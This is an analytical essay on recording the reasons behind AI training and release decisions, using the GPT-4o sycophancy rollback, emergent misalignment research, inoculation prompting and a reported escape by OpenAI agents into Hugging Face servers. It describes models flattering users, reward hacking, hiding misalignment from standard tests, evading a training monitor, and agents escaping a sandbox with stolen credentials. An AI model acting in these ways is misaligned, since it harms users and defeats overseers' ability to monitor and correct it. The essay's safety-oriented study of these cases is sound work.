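OpenAI's update to GPT-4o didn't break a rule of this kind. The company released it on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025 to ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

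OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The later account explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

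Changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose the main reward signal gives a frank answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and three separate changes each shift the balance by 1.2 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer 1.8 points ahead, so training still favours it, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.6 points.

Testing the changes one at a time can't reveal this. Ten changes have 1,023 possible combinations, far too many to test, but a company only has to test the one it intends to release. OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results from its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported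 sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable results. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

Following recorded links from the new feedback signal probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. As far as OpenAI's account shows, adding the signal only reduced the main reward signal's relative influence and didn't replace it. OpenAI described the main signal's role in restraining sycophancy after the event, and an earlier record could have included that link only if somebody had already known about it.

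A QOC record of the release decision might have been more useful. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, so "doesn't flatter users" was an obvious criterion for any new version. The team had no test to cite for it and could have entered only the testers' unease. That gap in the table wouldn't have proved that anything was wrong, but the people deciding would have had to look at it, whereas a list of good test results wouldn't have reminded them that a test was missing.

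OpenAI's own remedies partly address that gap. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to explain known limitations when it announces smaller updates.

### How narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

A thoughtful engineer might have predicted that rewarding thumbs-up clicks could lead to flattery, but other effects of training are much harder to foresee. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, or argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues,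 Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have since produced it with incorrect advice, training that rewards cheating, and even examples that look innocuous one by one, such as statements of aesthetic preference.

The code in the training data doesn't fully determine the effect of training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. A reviewer comparing the two sets of training files would find nearly identical code, even though one set produces a much more misaligned model.

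The paper traces the effect to a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity, called a persona subspace, that exist before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data gave a broad misalignment rate of 27.7%. When the researchers removed these patterns from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0.0%. Adding them to a model with no fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also made the misalignment worse. These results are good evidence that the patterns matter, but Domingues and colleagues point out that the cause is still in dispute, with each rival explanation supported by experiments on different data and models.

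Whatever causes this effect, a check that follows recorded links would not reliably catch it. In ordinary software, an engineer can at least try to list everything that depends on a component. Fine-tuning adjusts numbers that the model uses for all its work, so any claim about its behaviour might depend on any batch of training data. If a company recorded only the links it knew about, a batch of insecure code would lead the reviewer to claims about coding, none of which mention electrocution. If it recorded every possible link, each change would put every claim in doubt, and engineers would soon stop reading the warnings.

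*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. For closed models, where outsiders can't choose a stopping point, training in smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. The results are less reassuring for frontier developers because the effect was worse in larger models (the correlation with size was 0.67), and both models that showed it consistently had more than 200 billion parameters.

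Frontier developers have seen something similar in their own training. Anthropic attributes the destructive workarounds in early versions of Mythos Preview mainly to accidental misgeneralisation, of a kind that it wouldn't expect to leave direct evidence in the training data. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus to cheat for reward. The version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and they regard reward hacking as a plausible cause of the misalignment behind Anthropic's real incidents. However, when Anthropic tried to produce misaligned models on purpose, it found that small changes to its normal training don't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

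Inoculation prompting, a defence against emergent misalignment, needs a rationale record more than almost anything else in training. The developer tells the model during training that a certain kind of cheating is allowed. The model may still learn to cheat, but it is less likely to learn that it is the sort of model that breaks rules, and the broader misbehaviour doesn't follow. Anthropic uses this as a backup. A newcomer who didn't know the reason for it would see a training prompt that permits cheating as an obvious mistake and deleting it as a safety improvement.

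The same prompts can also interfere with the system Anthropic uses to monitor its training. In Anthropic's test, a key component of this system caught about 90% of the sample reward hacks and every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. It missed one of the hacks because an inoculation prompt had described that behaviour as permissible. Whoever maintains the prompts or the monitoring could learn about this interference from a record that linked the two.

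### What to test again

Nobody can list in advance what a training change will affect, so a developer has to test the changed model for behaviour that seems unrelated to the change. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark for this, with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, dangerous content and sycophancy. It compares each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and leaves out items on the subject of the training data. For nearly every harmful dataset, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the increase in the other models came from the bad answers, not from the prompts or fine-tuning itself.

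One study of eight open models and 13 datasets found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Earlier work had also found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave harmful recommendations.

A single score is not enough to check a safety justification. Suppose two updates both raise a company's overall misalignment score from 2% to 5%, one through more deception and the other through more abusive language. If the company's argument relies on the model answering its staff honestly, only the increase in deception undermines it. A record can help reviewers tell these cases apart by stating which behaviour each claim depends on. It also needs to include the old model's results and the exact version of the test, so that reviewers can tell whether a bad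 result is new.

The timing of tests also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends measuring alignment at several points during fine-tuning, because a model may be aligned halfway through and misaligned at the end. The GPT-4o update is a reason to repeat the tests on the final combination of changes, even if each change did well on its own.

Retesting can also miss problems. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when something in the conversation triggered it. In another experiment, ordinary safety training made a model that had learned to cheat for reward look fine in conversations, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A company that retested the model only in conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

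Tests also have to stay out of training, so Anthropic keeps three sets of material apart. When its audits or monitoring reveal a problem, staff build a small test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a fix. They take the training data for the fix from a different source and never train against the original audits, so the audits can still be used as an independent check afterwards. An engineer who didn't know the reason for this separation could easily undo it.

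Even so, Anthropic says that finding the most concerning behaviour before release remains difficult, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Mythos Preview, for instance, passed its review and then caused trouble in internal use. After a large training change, it would therefore be sensible for a company to start with limited, closely monitored use, and to write down beforehand what would make it withdraw the model. OpenAI took a weekend to decide this about GPT-4o, after the update had reached all its users.

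## What breaks when there is no single design team?

QOC suits a small group of people who are designing one thing together. It assumes that they are all answering the same question, agree on the criteria, can see the evidence, have the authority to choose, and expect to read the record later. Some of these assumptions already fit the GPT-4o update poorly, since the testers who felt uneasy didn't make the decision. All five look doubtful for the months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

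### Two questions about the same tests

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, because they needed information for a task.

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives that they were worried about how the company monitored its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) quotes a passage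 in which the employees say that no extra security measures followed.

The employees asked whether the tests were safe to run, and the executives answered a question about when the tests would finish. Each question would make a sensible QOC diagram. The conflict shows up only if somebody puts both questions in the same diagram, but QOC connects two questions only when one follows from an option in the other.

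The two sides also seem to have ranked the criteria differently. The employees apparently saw adequate monitoring as a required minimum, while the executives were willing to trade some of it for speed. The executives may also have had reasons beyond the schedule, such as confidence that the test environment would hold. A diagram with one column for monitoring and one for speed would not show these rankings or reasons.

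The evidence was scattered too. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. The e-mails were probably older than most of these signs. Anyone who noticed the signs would have had good reason to look up the earlier warning, but only if they knew it existed.

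The employees could object to the tests but evidently lacked the authority to stop them. They presumably wrote their e-mails for the executives who would read them that week, not for an engineer a year later. The later readers were newspaper reporters and members of Congress. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which twenty House Democrats raised the warnings with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

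### Who knows what

Even without a dispute, no single group at a frontier developer knows all the reasons for a release. The entries below for security and legal staff are typical examples, because companies publish little about either group.

| Group | What it may know that others don't | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Why a model behaves as it does | What caused the drop in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra |
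| Safety | What a safety claim depends on | Monitors need a readable chain of thought |
| Product | What users want | People in the trial liked the GPT-4o update |
| Security | What an agent can reach during a test | Which outside servers the test environment allows |
| Legal | What the company has promised, and to whom | A contract that limits how long it keeps customers' data |
| Executives | Deadlines, and which risks the company will accept | Tests had to finish in time for the release |
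| Outside evaluators | What insiders have misunderstood | METR's questions helped Anthropic find a misunderstanding about training on the chain of thought |
| AI agents | Why they wrote code in a certain way | An agent may lose its reasons when software compresses its earlier work |

A release can therefore depend on a claim whose owner doesn't know that another group has changed something the claim relies on, even when communication is no worse than usual. This happened with Anthropic's contractor platforms and with the exposed chains of thought at both companies.

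As an invented example, suppose a safety justification relies on 40 settings that other groups control. Each has a 10% chance of changing between the assessment and the release. If one changes, there is a 90% chance that somebody tells the owner of the claim. The chance that a particular setting changes without the owner hearing is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance that the owner hears about every change is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

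So at a company where people pass on nine changes in ten, one release in three would go out with a claim whose owner had missed a change. Most of the missed changes would be harmless, but nobody would know which ones. If an automatic notice raised the share of changes passed on from 90% to 99%, about one release in 25 would have this problem. The calculation treats the settings as independent, but changes probably bunch up before a launch, when people have the least time to tell each other about them.

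### Disagreement is what IBIS was for

Rittel designed IBIS for disputes like this one, where executives and safety staff wanted different things. An IBIS map doesn't need an agreed list of criteria. One person can take the position that testing should stop until the monitoring improves, another can object that this would delay the release, and the map records both.

The objection about separate groups is therefore stronger against QOC than against IBIS. In QOC, a plus sign under "finishes on time" looks like a neutral fact about the option, even though only one group at the company may care much about it. A small fix would be to note beside each criterion which group asked for it and whether that group considers it a minimum requirement.

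IBIS still requires people to join the same discussion and someone who can close an issue. It also does little for groups that don't disagree because they don't know about each other, such as the engineer who changes the reward function and the author of the safety report. McCall's "serves" link between questions is the useful part for them because it doesn't require a dispute.

Having a single team doesn't solve the problem either. Fischer and colleagues describe two university classes of about 20 students each that McCall taught in 1985. The students had to record their reasons in PHI while designing a shopping centre. This went well until they started drawing the buildings, and then it became practically impossible to get them to write anything down.

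McCall then asked two other students to document a separate design course as outside observers. They produced a 175-page record of a five-person project, but it too stopped soon after the drawing began, because the designers became unable or unwilling to talk to them. These were students, and there was no controlled comparison, but a company that plans to have a documentation team interview the people who build training environments may face the same problem. The interviews may stop at the stage when those people settle the details.

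### Records that cross organisations

Some communities do record the reasons for their design decisions, even though their members work for many employers. The programming languages Python and Rust both develop through public written proposals, in which people argue for a change and usually describe the alternatives. Contributors from rival companies can read the same proposals and code, and they know who will decide. Many expect to keep using the language for years, so they personally benefit from being able to look up why it works as it does.

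A secretive AI company has some of these conditions. It can require a written proposal for any change to training, and its managers can decide who has the last word, but it lacks readers. If only a few people may know how a model is built, only they can check the reasons for a decision, and most of them already know those reasons. Fischer and colleagues note that making the reasoning public lets more people criticise a decision, which lowers the chance of missing something important, and a secretive company gives up that benefit.

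Companies can share the reasons for some safety decisions without revealing much. The finding that penalising a model for bad thoughts teaches it to hide them applies to all companies' models and doesn't reveal how any of them is designed. Sharing is harder when the reason a model is difficult to monitor is a trade secret. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a secret technique behind GPT-6 Astra that had raised security concerns. A company that wanted to agree with its rivals not to use such techniques would have to discuss them with those rivals.

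Under the Transparency chapter of the EU Code of Practice, as Zacherl reproduces it, a model's original developer has to give a company building on the model the information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limitations, normally within 14 days of a request. If the second company fine-tunes the model and so becomes legally responsible for the new version, its duties should cover only the fine-tuning. The original developer may then know why the original training left something out, and the second company may know why it put something similar back, but neither knows both reasons.

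### Reasons to keep quiet

A written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit. Marcus, a harsh critic of OpenAI, predicts that if anyone sues the company over harm from its agents, the story of the ignored e-mails will be "Exhibit One". Company lawyers can presumably see the same risk in a good rationale record, which would show a plaintiff that the company knew about a safer option and turned it down.

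The same record could also help a company in court, but only if it shows that the company considered the risk and had a decent reason for its choice. A lawyer who doesn't yet know how things will turn out may well prefer to discuss the decision by phone and leave no written record.

Written records also make a company's later omissions easier to spot. In their October letter, the lawmakers pointed out that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the employees' warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar on 31 August. If the employees had raised them only in conversation, the lawmakers would have had much less evidence.

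Rules that require documentation can have a similar effect. The Code's Transparency chapter commits signatories to keeping old versions of a model's documentation as evidence of compliance for ten years after the model goes on the market, and to protecting them from unintended changes. These versions are very useful to later engineers, but people tend to write more carefully and less frankly when they know a regulator may read the document. The company could keep a franker working record for its own staff, but it would then have to explain any difference between that record and the official documentation.

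Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, outside such rules, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company can use that freedom to hide embarrassing facts or to protect a design from theft, and outsiders usually can't tell which it is doing.

Some reasons are lost even though nobody wants to hide them. Fischer and colleagues argue that a complete record is impossible, because designers make some decisions while drawing or building and aren't aware of their reasons. Somebody has to reconstruct these reasons afterwards. When several groups took part, the person who writes the final document also has to combine their accounts, and a disagreement that ended in a decision is the easiest thing to drop. The document may then give the impression that everybody agreed, even if every statement in it is true.

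### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may also fear for their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it independently.

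In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

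Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It also mentions the separate arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, a reminder that the company has real secrets to protect.

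The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They gave their side in a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, published on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), and in posts on X:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
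- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. By her account she had been given that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and couldn't remove it herself. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

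Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the two may not contradict each other on every point. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while according to the letter, internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". A general rule about sensitive information could be clear even if people had to guess how it applied to an unprecedented investigation with an outside evaluator. A dated record of the rule, and of what anyone was allowed to tell METR, would settle more of this than either side's later statements.

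The disappearing messages are a loss for record-keeping even if the motive was innocent, and many people use them just for privacy. If staff discuss safety most frankly in messages that are later deleted, later engineers won't be able to read the reasons they gave.

Korbak and colleagues also say that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and some evidence suggests that the culture was more open, at least until then. By their own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing the development of AI. But whoever is telling the truth, being unsure what the three did wrong is enough to deter an employee from putting an objection in writing.

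### Owners, dissent and divided responsibility

The simplest remedy for the missed changes is to give every important safety claim a named owner and to notify that person automatically when a linked setting changes. The owner also needs the power to delay the change until someone has answered the question it raises. Without that power, the owner can only raise the question, as the two employees who sent the e-mails did.

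But owners leave, sometimes without warning. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Korbak had worked on why Astra-class models were harder to monitor. If either owned a claim, that claim had no owner once they were dismissed. Each claim should therefore also have a deputy owner, and the record should make sense to somebody who has never met the owner.

Keeping dissent in the record is harder but might have helped more in the Hugging Face case. An entry about the monitoring of tests could have looked something like this:

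| Part of the record | What it might have contained |
|---|---|
| Question | Can we go on testing the new models with the present monitoring? |
| Decision | Yes, so that the models can come out on time |
| Dissent | Two employees think the monitoring is inadequate for these models |
| Reply | Why the executives accept the risk |
| Reopen if | A model gets around any restriction in its test environment |

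The last line matters most. The signs that Sabin describes would have met its condition weeks before the breach, and the executives would have had to reconsider their decision. They could hardly have refused to write the line on the grounds of delay, since it causes delay only if the dissenters turn out to be right. Fischer and colleagues make a related point about predictions. Designers often get them wrong, but a company that writes them down can compare them with what happens later and learn from the difference.

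These practices have limits. A condition for reopening a decision has no effect if nobody notices it has been met, and OpenAI missed some of the signs. Anonymity offers little protection in a team of six, where everyone can guess who wrote an objection. If every decision must include some dissent, people will write mild objections just to meet the requirement. The legal problem also remains, because the table above would be strong evidence in a lawsuit.

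Software can do part of the job, since an automatic alert doesn't require anyone to risk a career. Constantin reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face breach through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but the company already knew about the breach when it ran the replay, and future incidents may look different. An alert still has to reach someone willing to stop a test that is holding up a release.

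The EU Code addresses this problem in Measure 8.1, under which signatories should define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation, with separate responsibilities for oversight, ownership, support and assurance. For the claim that monitors can rely on the chain of thought, a board committee might oversee how the company handles the risk, and the head of research might own it. A central risk team might support the head of research by maintaining the links between claims and code, and internal auditors or an outside body such as METR might provide assurance.

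The advantage is that someone besides the person who wants the model finished on time also judges whether the claim still holds. But the measure assigns people to risks, which are much broader than individual claims. A head of research who is responsible for "loss of control" won't hear about one line in a configuration file unless somebody has linked that line to the risk.

Assurance also depends on access, because an evaluator who sees only what the company chooses to send can check whether the argument is consistent but not whether the training run matched it. On 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a reason to back away from that promise.

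The Code also commits signatories, including OpenAI, to promoting a "healthy risk culture", which is difficult to verify from the outside. One request in the researchers' letter, that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, is much easier to check. Written rules would help the company if its account of the dismissals is correct, because the next violation would be easier to prove, and would help the staff if the researchers' account is correct.
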